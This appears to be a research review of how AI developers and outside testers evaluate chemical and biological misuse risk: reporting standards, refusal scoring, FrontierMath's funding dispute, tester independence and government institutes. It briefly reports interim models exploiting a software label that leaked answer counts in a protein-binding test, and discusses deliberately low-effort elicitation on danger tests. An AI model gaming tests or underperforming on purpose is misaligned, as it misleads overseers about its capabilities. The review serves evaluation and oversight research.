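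Hong and colleagues later combined the results from all five tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range ran from 0.74, which would mean the models made success less likely, to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison, but it is probably the better guide to the models' effect. A modest benefit fits both the faster progress and the lack of extra completions.

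The trial suggests several reasons a model can outscore virologists on a test but give a novice little help. Specialists write VCT's questions in technical language and include the relevant details, whereas a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice a wrong answer. About two-thirds of the original VCT questions come with an image, but 40% of the participants who had models never uploaded one. On the DNA assembly task, the models often produced incorrect sequences. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe.

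Outsiders could not have found this gap just by reading VCT's questions, because finding it required people to do laboratory work. The trial has its own validity problems. Active Site simplified some of the tasks and supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. But an attacker might have more than eight weeks and stronger motivation. Participants also had only four hours of training in using the models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

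The models are also out of date. Most of them were available by June 2025, and GPT-5 arrived only in the last weeks of the trial. The highest VCT score in SecureBio's testing has since risen by about ten points, but the trial results can't establish whether that increase makes a model more useful to a novice.

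## What do developers report about private tests?

A model report is often the only evidence outsiders have about a private test. For a public test, readers can usually look up details the report omits, such as the number of questions or how human experts scored. Developers vary widely in how much they disclose about private tests, and some of the details they have left out would change how a reader should interpret a score.

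### The STREAM standard

In August 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which proposes a standard for what reports should include about a model's chemical and biological tests. STREAM stands for Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports. The team consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies before publishing the standard, which has 28 criteria in six groups.

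| Group | Criteria | Examples of what a report should state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which kind of misuse the test is about, and what score would rule a capability in or out |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number of items, the answer format and who wrote the answer key |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Which version of the model the evaluator tested, and how it tried to get the model's best performance |
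| Model performance | 3 | The average or highest score, its margin of error and the number of runs |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Who the human experts were, and how they scored |
| Results interpretation | 5 | What evidence would have changed the conclusion, and how long staff had to consider the results before release |

At most 23 of the 28 criteria apply to any one test, because some are alternatives. For example, three apply only when people grade the answers, and another three only when a model does.

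Each criterion has a minimum requirement and a fuller one. A report gets 1 point if it meets both, 0.5 if it meets only the minimum, and 0 otherwise. For example, a report gets half a point for stating how many items the model answered. To get the full point, a developer that used only part of a test must also give the size of the whole test and explain how it chose the part. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it gets full marks on every criterion, but they award half points because incomplete information can still be useful.

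STREAM scores how well a test is reported, not how good the test is, so a developer could get full marks for accurately describing a bad test. It also counts only information in the model report itself, so a developer gets no credit for an expert baseline that the test's designers published elsewhere.

One criterion calls for an example question and answer, which is difficult to provide if the question is hazardous. McCaslin and colleagues allow developers to black out the sensitive parts, and illustrate this with an invented question about modifying a pathogen. They removed the pathogen's name, the trait to be changed and the steps of the answer. They kept the structure of the question, the approximate length of the longer missing passages, and a note that the question was in the 54th percentile for difficulty. A reader could still see that the test requires a long, detailed protocol, not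 just a fact.

Some other details, such as how the evaluator got around a model's safeguards, may be too sensitive to publish even in part. A developer can withhold them without losing marks if it confirms in the model report that it shared those specific details with an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, and that party provides a statement about them. McCaslin and colleagues allow this third-party attestation wherever the developer reasonably believes that publication would be against the public interest. The value of an attestation, like that of a confidential audit, depends on how much access the third party had.

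### Three reports from 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) uses the STREAM reporting standard to score the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed reports of spring 2025, so they probably make the industry look better than it was. The companies published all three before STREAM existed, so the scores show what they chose to disclose, not how well they followed the standard.

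For most of the tests, two researchers scored the report separately. Only one did the initial scoring for Gemini, for lack of time. All three researchers then discussed the scores, settled disagreements, occasionally by majority vote, and sent the results to the companies for comment. All three had helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that reasonable people could disagree with some of their scores.

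Of the 23 criteria in the comparison, 16 were each met, in part or in full, by at least one report. No report met the other seven. Reed and colleagues single out three of those seven: an example question, a full account of elicitation, and a concrete statement of what evidence would have changed the conclusion. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but did not explain how different results would have combined to raise or lower the risk rating.

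OpenAI and Anthropic gave a human baseline for VCT but no confidence intervals for their results. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models, so readers could see that it did better than the older models but not how it compared with humans.

Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications to Google DeepMind's chart. Gemini 2.5 Pro then appeared to beat the experts on three of the six tests and to be possibly within the margin of error on the other three. The VCT comparison makes Gemini look better than it was, however, because the experts took a harder version in which they had to select every correct statement, while Gemini had to select only one.

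In the o3 report, OpenAI's reporting varies between tests. For ProtocolQA, which FutureHouse had published as a multiple-choice test, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria. It clearly explained that it had changed the questions to require written answers. For its long-form biorisk questions, a private set developed with Gryphon Scientific, OpenAI at least partly met only 8 of 22.

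Two tests are too few to show that developers generally describe private tests less fully. But omissions about the private set are worse for readers because there may be no other source, whereas they can look for missing details about ProtocolQA in FutureHouse's paper. STREAM scores don't reflect this difference because they are based only on what is in the model report.

### What readers learned about a 33-question test

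The Claude 4 report includes a private test called "Bioweapons knowledge questions", which Reed and colleagues attribute to the consultancy Deloitte. Anthropic says the test has 33 questions and covers biological weapons and "specific steps of the weaponization pathway". Reed and colleagues point out that this description leaves out what a model has to do. The questions might ask for facts or for a plan, and a good answer might be a short summary or detailed technical instructions. A model that can recall facts about historical weapons programmes is much less worrying than a model that can plan a new programme, but both could get the same score.

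Readers can at least work out how precise a score is from the number of questions. The 95% margin of error is about 1.96 times the standard error. If a model scored 60% on this 33-question test, the margin would be $1.96 \times \sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4 / 33}$, or about 17 points. Its true ability could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 77%, so readers could not tell whether it was above or below a threshold of 50% or 70%. Two models would have to differ by about 24 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation, or somewhat less if they tended to fail on the same questions. Reducing the margin to five points would take about 370 questions.

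Running the same 33 questions again would not reduce the margin, though it would show how much the model's answers vary from run to run. Evaluators sometimes report only that variation. SecureBio gives GPT-5.5's score on VCT as 52.0% ± 0.3%, which appears to describe the variation between ten or more runs on the same 322 questions. The margin is about 5.5 points when the score is used to estimate how well the model would do on other virology problems. McCaslin and colleagues let the evaluator choose which measure to report, so either figure could meet their standard, and a reader who doesn't know which was reported could be far too confident in the score.

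Publishing one example question would have told readers much more about the 33-question test. Reed and colleagues argue that publishing a single question carries much less risk of contamination than publishing a whole test, and that the developer can black out anything dangerous. Anthropic could also have asked for a 34th question of the same type, written only for publication, and kept all 33 original questions private.

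### How scoring choices change a result

OpenAI tested o3 on an early version of VCT in which the model had to select a single correct answer. o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59%, so a reader would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology. When SecureBio later tested both models in the all-or-nothing form it recommends, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

OpenAI had stated which form it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out. But readers could not tell how much the choice mattered. Anyone who compared o3's 59% with the 22.1% that experts averaged on the harder form would have put the model 37 points ahead, when the like-for-like lead was about 22 points.

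Reed and colleagues suggest that scores on the easier form may have reached their ceiling. A ceiling of 59% for both models would be strangely low on a test that asks for only one correct answer, though wrong answer keys might explain part of this. The early version also had slightly different questions, so the answer form may not account for the whole difference.

How an evaluator counts refusals can also change a result. Suppose a model refuses a share $r$ of the questions and correctly answers a share $q$ of the rest. The evaluator can count the refusals as wrong, leave them out, or count them as right, assuming the model knew the answers. The table applies these three rules to OpenAI models on World-Class Biology, SecureBio's test of rare specialist knowledge. SecureBio published the refusal rates and the scores with refusals left out, and the other two columns follow from those. The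 table assumes that GPT-5.5's published score also leaves out refusals.

| Model | Refused, $r$ | Counted as wrong, $(1-r)q$ | Left out, $q$ | Counted as right, $(1-r)q + r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | About 16% | 53% | 63.2% | 69% |
| GPT-5.4 | About 16% | 48% | 57.2% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | About 16% | 47% | 56.2% | 63% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.9% | 51% | 53.2% | 56% |

GPT-5.5 ranks last if SecureBio excludes refusals and second if it counts them as wrong. This choice matters far more for a model that refuses most of a test. Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test but scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the rest, so its total score would be below 10% if refusals counted as wrong and above 96% if they counted as right.

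The best way to score refusals depends on what the reader wants to know. Counting them as wrong shows roughly how much help an ordinary user would get. For a dangerous-capability test, counting refusals as right is the most cautious choice, because somebody may find a way around them. But a model that refused every question would then score 100% even if it knew nothing. Leaving refusals out avoids both extremes, but it compares models on different questions.

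How refusals are scored can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. In the GPT-6 Astra report, OpenAI gives results for 60 unpublished questions on hands-on knowledge that it developed with Gryphon Scientific. Astra scored 63.33% with refusals counted as wrong and 90.00% with them counted as right, and the threshold for concern is 80%. These scores correspond to 38 and 54 questions, so Astra must have refused or avoided 16. If OpenAI had left those out, the score would have been 38 out of 44, or about 86%.

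OpenAI treated Astra as above the threshold. If it had published only the first figure, readers would have thought the model fell well short of the experts. OpenAI also warns that large changes from earlier models' scores mostly reflect safety training, not changes in capability.

Deciding what counts as a refusal can be difficult. On ABLE, SecureBio's set of protein-design tasks, GPT-5.5 sometimes said it could not help and then gave a partly or fully correct answer. On one task, it included a refusal in every run and still earned marks. SecureBio's corrected score excludes every run that contains a refusal statement, so it doesn't reflect the help the model gave in some of those runs.

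### OpenAI's reports in 2026

OpenAI's reports on GPT-5.5, from April 2026, and GPT-6 Astra, from September, show how one developer's reporting has changed.

| Detail | GPT-5.5 report | GPT-6 Astra report |
|---|---|---|
| Virology questions from SecureBio | 350, described as multiple-choice | 322, with the all-or-nothing marking explained |
| Size of the hands-on knowledge test | Not given | 60 questions |
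| SecureBio's findings | Summarised in words | Summarised with scores |
| Findings of the US government's CAISI on biology | Summarised in words | None in the section on biological capabilities |
| Example of a biology question | None | None |

In its April report, OpenAI described the virology questions as held out, the hands-on knowledge test as unpublished and the protein-binding data as proprietary. In its September report, it added three tests that use unpublished experimental results, which it explained in much more detail than Anthropic had explained its 33 questions.

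For one of the new tests, the company Velocity Bio supplied OpenAI with laboratory measurements of 411 mutations in a human protein. The model is given about half of the measurements and has to predict the rest. Its score is the share of the variation in the results that its predictions explain, averaged over three datasets. Astra scored 0.40, against a threshold of 0.60. A biologist could judge from this description, without seeing any of the data, whether the task is relevant to designing a pathogen.

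OpenAI is less clear about a test in which models predict which animal cells certain bat coronaviruses can enter. It reports a "composite score" of 0.42 for Astra and a threshold of 0.75, but does not give the formula for combining the results. It based both thresholds, which it calls preliminary, on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts.

OpenAI also disclosed a flaw that outsiders would have had little chance of finding. Each question in its protein-binding test has five candidates, exactly one of which binds. The test is meant to hide that number from the model, but a label in the test software revealed it, and some interim versions of the model detected this. OpenAI is retiring the test, partly because of this flaw.

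The Astra report gives three VCT scores. One is 55.78%, with refusals counted as wrong, and another is 63.11%, with refusals counted as right. The third is 57.8%, from SecureBio, which tested a pre-release version and left refusals out. The scores would seem contradictory if the report didn't explain these differences.

OpenAI has described some scores inconsistently from one report to the next. In April, it described 54% on ProtocolQA as the experts' consensus score, but in September it called the same figure the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. The first would normally mean a group's score after pooling its answers, and the second would mean one strong individual's score. OpenAI also described VCT's 22.1% first as a median and later as a mean.

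Two thresholds also differ. In the April report, the level of concern was 50% for protein binding and 80% for a DNA design test. In September, OpenAI wrote that it had used 30% and 90% "in the past", without mentioning the April figures. It may have changed them in between. None of these discrepancies affects a conclusion, because the models scored far below both versions of the two thresholds, and Astra was below 54% on ProtocolQA whichever way OpenAI treated refusals. If a model scored closer to a threshold, readers would need to know which description was right, and only OpenAI could tell them.

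OpenAI withheld CAISI's results more completely than any others. According to OpenAI, CAISI's tests of GPT-5.5 "did not indicate a broad increase" in biological capabilities relevant to national security, compared with a version of GPT-5 that had few refusals. OpenAI gives no scores or example scenarios, so readers can't tell whether that version of GPT-5 was already a cause for concern. Keeping such scenarios secret would be reasonable under STREAM's attestation rule, but the rule calls for a statement from the independent party, and this is OpenAI's summary. Readers can check OpenAI's account of SecureBio's work on GPT-5.5 more easily because SecureBio published its own report, including scores and refusal rates.

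The three main gaps that Reed and colleagues found in 2025 largely remain. Neither of OpenAI's 2026 reports includes an example of a biology question, even though OpenAI published partly redacted ones in a 2024 study. Both reports use the same general sentence about having tried "a variety of elicitation methods", although they list the tools that models could use on some of the design tasks. The Astra report gives a threshold for each test but not the number of tests a model would have to pass or fail for OpenAI to change its overall rating. OpenAI rated Astra "High" after it exceeded three of the four relevant thresholds, but a reader can't tell whether two would have been enough.

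OpenAI's reporting has therefore improved in the numbers it gives and in how it describes its newer tests, but not much in the areas where all three companies fell short in 2025. Its progress doesn't show whether Anthropic, Google or xAI has done the same. Any developer could easily provide some of the missing details. Reflection's report on Beam gave the date of its VCT version, the number of questions and the scoring rule, without revealing the content of the questions.

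## Does it matter who pays for and owns the test?

Who pays for and owns the test matters, although the terms of the contract can matter more than the money. A developer that owns a test can study its questions, and one that pays an outside tester can hire another after a bad result. The contract's publication terms determine whether the public learns of that result, and outsiders rarely see them.

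### Four arrangements

A developer can write its own test items, buy them from a contractor, fund an outside body's test, or have its model tested by a body it doesn't pay. Contracts for bought items are rarely public, so the contractor row below describes the usual arrangement for commissioned work.

| Arrangement | Example | Who sees the items and key | Who may publish results | Who can drop a bad result |
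|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer writes the items | OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Developer buys the items | OpenAI's question set with Gryphon Scientific | Developer and contractor | Developer | Developer |
| Developer funds an outside body's test | FrontierMath | Epoch AI sees everything, OpenAI most of it | Each may publish its own runs | Each can withhold only its own runs |
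| Outside body tests without payment | SecureBio's unfunded assessments | SecureBio, though the items pass through the developer's servers | SecureBio, and the developer in its model report | Each can leave it out of its own report only |

A developer that writes or buys the test questions also controls the scoring and the publication. In a speech reported in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, criticised the standard practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

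Using an outside tester doesn't guarantee that anyone will publish the results. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own, tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements. It explains in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had no right to share its findings outside the companies, and that nobody should call the work an audit.

A developer can pay for a test without controlling whether the results are published. In July 2025, xAI paid Epoch AI to run Grok 4 on FrontierMath and also supplied computing credits. Epoch signed no non-disclosure agreement and kept the right to publish any result, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. It published Grok 4's score of 2% on the hardest tier and noted that technical errors had affected 8 of the 48 problems.

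### Who knew about OpenAI's role in FrontierMath

FrontierMath tests mathematics, but the dispute over its ownership shows what can go wrong with any private test. The investor Nat Friedman funded a pilot, and OpenAI then commissioned 300 problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI owns these problems. Epoch may test any company's models on them and publish the scores, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the questions or answers to anyone else.

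Epoch announced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI. Their agreement required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before naming the company publicly. Epoch asked before the November announcement, but OpenAI agreed only in time for its own announcement of o3 on 20 December, which included a record FrontierMath score. Epoch then added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, but did not explain that OpenAI owned the problems and could see most of the answers.

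OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath came out in January 2025, after a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that many of the question writers had not known about it. Epoch had told the writers to keep the problems secret and not to send them by email. Most believed that only Epoch would use their work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

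Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied to the post and called this a mistake. Epoch had told only some of the mathematicians that an AI company was funding the work, and it had not named the company. He said the contract had prevented disclosure, but Epoch's fuller account acknowledges that the contract had allowed it to tell every contributor that an AI company was the sponsor.

The cost of building FrontierMath helps explain why Epoch wanted a sponsor. One commenter used Epoch's job advertisements to estimate that cost at between $400,000 and $2 million. A biology test is also expensive if specialists must write and review every question, and AI companies are among the few organisations with both the money and an immediate use for such a test.

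### What OpenAI could see

Besiroglu's reply mentioned a holdout that OpenAI had not seen. At about the same time, Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote that Epoch was still developing this holdout. Epoch later described it as a set of 50 problems, not yet final, for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. So when OpenAI announced o3's score, Epoch had no finished holdout to check it with.

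Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* (2026) gives exact figures for OpenAI's access. They predate the corrections of June 2026.

| Part of FrontierMath | Private problems | Questions OpenAI has | Solutions OpenAI has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 290 | 237 |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 |

OpenAI had promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Some readers of the LessWrong post urged Epoch to get the promise in writing. One of the question writers doubted that this would help much, because nobody could check whether OpenAI had kept the promise. A written promise would at least increase the legal risk of breaking it, particularly if an employee later reported the breach.

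Other readers worried less about training than about OpenAI using its copy to compare experimental versions of a model, while competitors had to wait for Epoch to test a finished one. The promise Besiroglu described did not cover this use. Several commenters also believed that mathematicians had contributed to warn the public about dangerous progress, but had instead given a developer a goal to work toward.

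### Why o3 scored 25% and then 10%

In December 2024, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that o3 could score over 25% with "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model used a lot of computing power to answer. Romer notes in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that no earlier model had scored above 2%. Crouse (2025) reports in *OpenAI's o3* that Epoch published its own result of about 10% on 18 April 2025.

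Epoch suggested several possible reasons. OpenAI might have used more computing power or a better scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a problem in stages. It might also have tested the model on different problems, since an earlier version of the set had 180 and Epoch's had 290. *Nobody's Perfect*, a news report on the gap, adds that the version of o3 OpenAI released in April used less computing power than the one that scored 25%.

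The change in problems probably can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 correct answers. If the later set included all 180, a model that solved the same 45 and none of the new problems would still score 15.5%. The change alone could have lowered the score to 10% only if Epoch had dropped many of the problems o3 had solved.

The available evidence gives little reason to think that OpenAI cheated. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the Tier 1–3 problems whose solutions OpenAI had, and 42% of those whose solutions Epoch had held back. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of the held-back ones. Neither difference was statistically significant. An older model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that five of them were among the 20 that Epoch had held back.

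These comparisons could have missed a moderate advantage. With 237 problems in one group and 53 in the other, the gap on Tiers 1–3 would have to exceed about 12.5 points to be distinguishable from chance in a one-sided test. The comparisons also cover later models, so they can't confirm OpenAI's original figure for o3.

Results from GPQA, a public test of difficult science questions, are somewhat reassuring. Epoch AI ran the test itself and found that most of the scores developers had reported closely matched its own. But developers know that anyone can rerun a public test. Only OpenAI and Epoch had the FrontierMath questions, and for four months only OpenAI had published a FrontierMath result for o3.

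Glazer said at the time that he personally believed OpenAI's score was legitimate, but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test. This position was reasonable but awkward for Epoch, whose name was on the benchmark. Even if OpenAI had been honest, it had no way to prove it, because the people who might have checked its score had taken its money without disclosing it.

On a dangerous-capability test, a developer has more to gain from a low score. The developer could get one by giving the model little computing power and a basic scaffold, and could then report the result truthfully. If FrontierMath had measured a dangerous skill and the rule-out threshold had been 20%, Epoch's run of o3 would have ruled the skill out and OpenAI's would not have. Whoever pays for a test should therefore not decide alone how much computing power and scaffolding the model gets.

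### What Epoch has changed

In January 2025, Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose both publicly. It now discloses both on its FrontierMath pages. Although the money has already been spent, the ownership arrangement remains. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which covers the corrected problems, still states that OpenAI has exclusive access to part of the benchmark.

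Epoch AI chose different terms for a newer benchmark of unsolved math problems, which Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, paid for with a grant. The questions are public and have no known answers to leak, according to Epoch's *FrontierMath* page on these open problems. Epoch withholds only the programs that check proposed solutions. It charges for access to them but commits to offering access uniformly and never exclusively.

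This would be hard to copy in virology. A computer can check whether a polynomial has the right property even if nobody has found one before, but it can't check a diagnosis of a failed cell culture without an expert's answer or a new experiment. The funding terms would be easier to copy, since the owner of a biology test could also offer every developer the same access at the same price.

### SecureBio's rules and the AEF-1 standard

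SecureBio is a member of the AI Evaluator Forum and helped to write the forum's AEF-1 standard for independent testing. The table summarises how SecureBio says it applies the standard and what influence a developer may still have.

| Subject | SecureBio's practice | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Asks for a version close to the public product and one without safety filters or safety training, then reports what it received | The developer decides what to provide |
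| Payment | Sometimes asks a company to cover its costs, discloses whether it did, and never accepts payment that depends on the results | The company can choose another tester next time |
| Analysis | Chooses its own methods and writes its own conclusions | The developer sees the report before publication |
| Redaction | Removes hazardous details and company secrets, and states whether this affects the conclusions | Readers can't check what it removed |

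If SecureBio had too little access to reach a sound judgement, it promises to say so in its public report. This rule is useful because a weak result from a heavily restricted model could otherwise seem reassuring. SecureBio decides which details are hazardous by checking them against the prompts that every model should refuse under BioTIER, or by consulting people in universities, civil society and government.

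The payment rule removes the most direct incentive, a bonus for a favourable result, but testers would still want to be hired again. Covering costs includes paying staff, so a tester that relied on one developer for half its budget would find it hard to upset that developer, even if every contract paid the same regardless of the result. SecureBio discloses funding for each assessment, but readers would also need to know what share of its total income comes from each company.

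Testers can have other ties to a developer. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that staff who used to work for an AI company may own shares they can't yet sell, and that others may hope to work for one later. *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposed template for reporting AI evaluations, covers conflicts of interest, payment and incentives, and the selection process. The selection process is especially important because a developer that always picks agreeable testers can get favorable reports without interfering in them.

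### When the tester also helps to build the model

SecureBio also does work that makes its independence harder to judge. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report in *SecureBio AI* that SecureBio gave developers training datasets and lists of dangerous biological topics, which the developers used to filter the data for several leading models. SecureBio also licenses its tests to several developers. Its other funding includes a multi-year grant from the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving and contracts with public bodies.

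The filtering work may well make models safer, and few organisations know enough about both biology and AI to do it. But if SecureBio then tests one of those models, it is partly testing its own work. The same people may decide which topics are dangerous enough to filter and which belong in the test. The filter could then fit the test too closely even if nobody at the developer has seen the questions.

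Suppose the list covers 80% of the topics in SecureBio's test but only 40% of what an attacker would need to know. If filtering cuts the model's accuracy on listed topics from 50% to 30% and leaves it at 50% on everything else, the test score falls by 16 points, to 34%. Accuracy on what the attacker needs falls by only 8 points, to 42%, so the test would make the filter look twice as effective as it is.

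Separate teams would help if the people who write the filtering lists never saw the test questions. But both teams would still share an employer and probably the same view of which pathogens matter most. SecureBio has both the test and the lists, so it could also measure how much they overlap and report scores separately for topics on and off the lists. This would show whether the filter fits the test too closely, without disclosing any questions.

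How independent the tester needs to be depends on the result. If SecureBio reports that a model it helped to filter still scores dangerously high, the finding counts against its own work, so disclosing its role is probably enough. If it reports a low score, a body that had no part in the filtering should also test the model, using questions it wrote itself. Mueller and Donoughe claim that the filtering reduces dangerous capabilities and preserves useful ones, but they give no measurements and don't name the models. Readers of their review therefore can't tell which test results need this independent check.

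### The developers' view

The Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading developers, argued in an August 2025 report that outside tests can complement a company's own but can't replace them, because internal teams know their systems better. The Forum also said that testers should receive only the information they need and should show that they can protect it.

The report distinguishes between checking a developer's existing tests, testing the model with independent methods, and adding expertise that the developer lacks. These roles differ greatly in independence. A contractor who writes virology questions for a developer is adding expertise, and may never learn how the developer used them. When a developer mentions "external experts" in a model report without specifying their role, readers learn little about how independent the testing was.

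The Forum has a fair point that repeating a large set of tests takes time and computing power, and that few people understand both biosecurity and how to get the best performance from a model. But under its approach, developers choose when to bring in outsiders and how much to show them. The report calls for sustainable funding but doesn't propose rules on who should pay or require unfavourable findings to be published.

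### A common fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund, which would choose the testers and pay them. They compare the present arrangement to the energy company Enron's relationship with its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which also earned millions from Enron in consulting fees and overlooked signs of fraud. Each developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for companies spending between $19 billion and $100 billion. Large American companies pay their financial auditors similar amounts.

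An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The non-profit would set minimum standards for testers, move them to a different company after a set period, and give them a protected way to report interference. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum provide the initial money, perhaps by expanding its existing AI Safety Fund.

A fund would make it harder for a developer to punish a tester by withholding the next contract. But a developer that disliked the results could stop contributing if membership were voluntary. It could also pay its share and still refuse to give testers a version of the model without safeguards. Koivula and Tlaie recognise that money alone is not enough and also call for standards, accreditation and liability laws.

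Rotation would be particularly difficult in biology because there are few qualified testers and one of them, SecureBio, owns the best-known tests. If the fund replaced SecureBio, the new tester would have to license SecureBio's questions or spend months writing its own, and its scores might not be comparable with earlier ones. The fund could avoid this by buying the tests as well as paying for the testing, so that new testers could use the same questions.

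## What changes when a public body holds the test?

A government institute could do much of what Koivula and Tlaie want from a common fund. It can own the questions, put them to every developer's models and pay its staff regardless of the results. It can also use secret information that private testers are not allowed to see. But Britain and the United States publish little about their biological and chemical tests, and both governments rely on developers to give them access to the models.

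### What a government can add

A public body has the clearest advantage when testing what models know about nuclear weapons. US law treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment someone produces it, even if that person has never worked for the government. A company therefore can't share a realistic test freely among its staff, and staff without security clearance couldn't tell whether a model's answers were right. The advantage is smaller in biology because most of the relevant science is in published papers, though officials may know more about what past weapons programmes tried and where they failed.

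A government also has no model to sell, so its officials don't lose customers by reporting a dangerously high score. But they may still care about the result. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026) lists "the state of international AI competition" among the things testing helps the government understand. An administration that wants American companies to win that competition may not welcome bad news about them.

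A public body could also give every developer the same test. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024) recommended this to CAISI's predecessor for biological AI models, such as those that design proteins. The government or a third party would provide the tests, so developers wouldn't each have to invent their own. The center argued that one central set would be fairer to developers and easier to review and update. It also acknowledged that a single set may be hard to build because biological models work in such different ways. Language models are easier to test this way because they can all answer the same written questions.

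If a shared test's answer key is wrong or its questions leak, every developer's result is affected at once, and there may be no second test to reveal the problem.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, tests leading models under voluntary agreements with their developers. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* is the main public account of its chemical and biological work. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) calls the report the institute's first public overview of two years of testing.

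AISI has its own question sets in chemistry and biology, covering general knowledge, experiment design and laboratory techniques. People with PhDs or equivalent experience set the baselines, which are 48% for chemistry and 38% for biology. Elsewhere in its report, AISI gives the average score of biology PhD holders as 40–50%, which doesn't match the 38% baseline.

According to AISI, models now exceed its expert baseline by up to 60%. This must be a relative figure, since adding 60 points to the chemistry baseline of 48% would give more than 100%. On the biology set, a 60% relative improvement would mean a score of about 61%. AISI also reports that models are up to 90% better than experts at helping to troubleshoot laboratory experiments.

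techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that AISI's results are aggregated to show broad trends. They establish that the best models have overtaken AISI's experts on its questions, but they are much less useful for judging whether a developer was right to release a particular model.

AISI also studied how much models help novices. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts with access to models were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for viral recovery (recreating a virus from scratch) as those using the internet alone. In Active Site's trial, by contrast, models did not help more people finish the core tasks. Both results could be right, because writing a workable protocol is easier than carrying it out.

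AISI makes the stronger claim that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. That would be more worrying, but it is hard to assess without the number of participants and the success rate of people who had no model. Hong and colleagues published both figures for Active Site's trial, so their less dramatic finding is the better evidence for now.

### The US centre

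By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. It signed new agreements that month with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued on revised terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Developers often give CAISI models with few or no safeguards, and the agreements allow for testing in classified environments. Experts from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce.

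The results go to officials and to the developers, who can use them to improve their products. NIST did not promise in its announcement to publish them.

When a public body holds the test, the public may see only a one-sentence summary of the results. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 report, for example, summarizes CAISI's results by saying that it found no broad increase in biological capability over GPT-5. CAISI had tested two checkpoints, one representative of the launch version and one that refused fewer biological requests.

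The word "broad" doesn't rule out a large increase in a narrow ability, such as carrying out the one step that an attacker couldn't manage alone. The tests also measured help to experts, so they don't address the risk from novices. The same report includes results from the UK's AISI on cybersecurity but none on biology, so it is unclear whether AISI tested the model on biology at all.

More is public about DualChem, a chemistry test that Scale AI built with CAISI and announced in October 2026. By then the government had renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 unpublished questions that could have harmless or harmful uses, on subjects such as molecular design and methods of synthesis. Experts wrote the questions, and reviewers with PhD-level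 training checked them.

Scale ran about 30 leading models on DualChem. They were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached roughly 67%. The models did not refuse more often when they judged a question to be high in risk and low in benefit, although Scale's researchers had expected them to. They usually answered even the questions they had recognised as potentially dual-use.

The government chose chemistry as the subject, but a contractor, Scale, built the test and published the scores. That weakens the claim that the tester has no stake in the result. Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. The purchase doesn't show any bias in DualChem, but a government that relies on contractors for its tests takes on their conflicts of interest.

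### Nuclear tests that nobody can show

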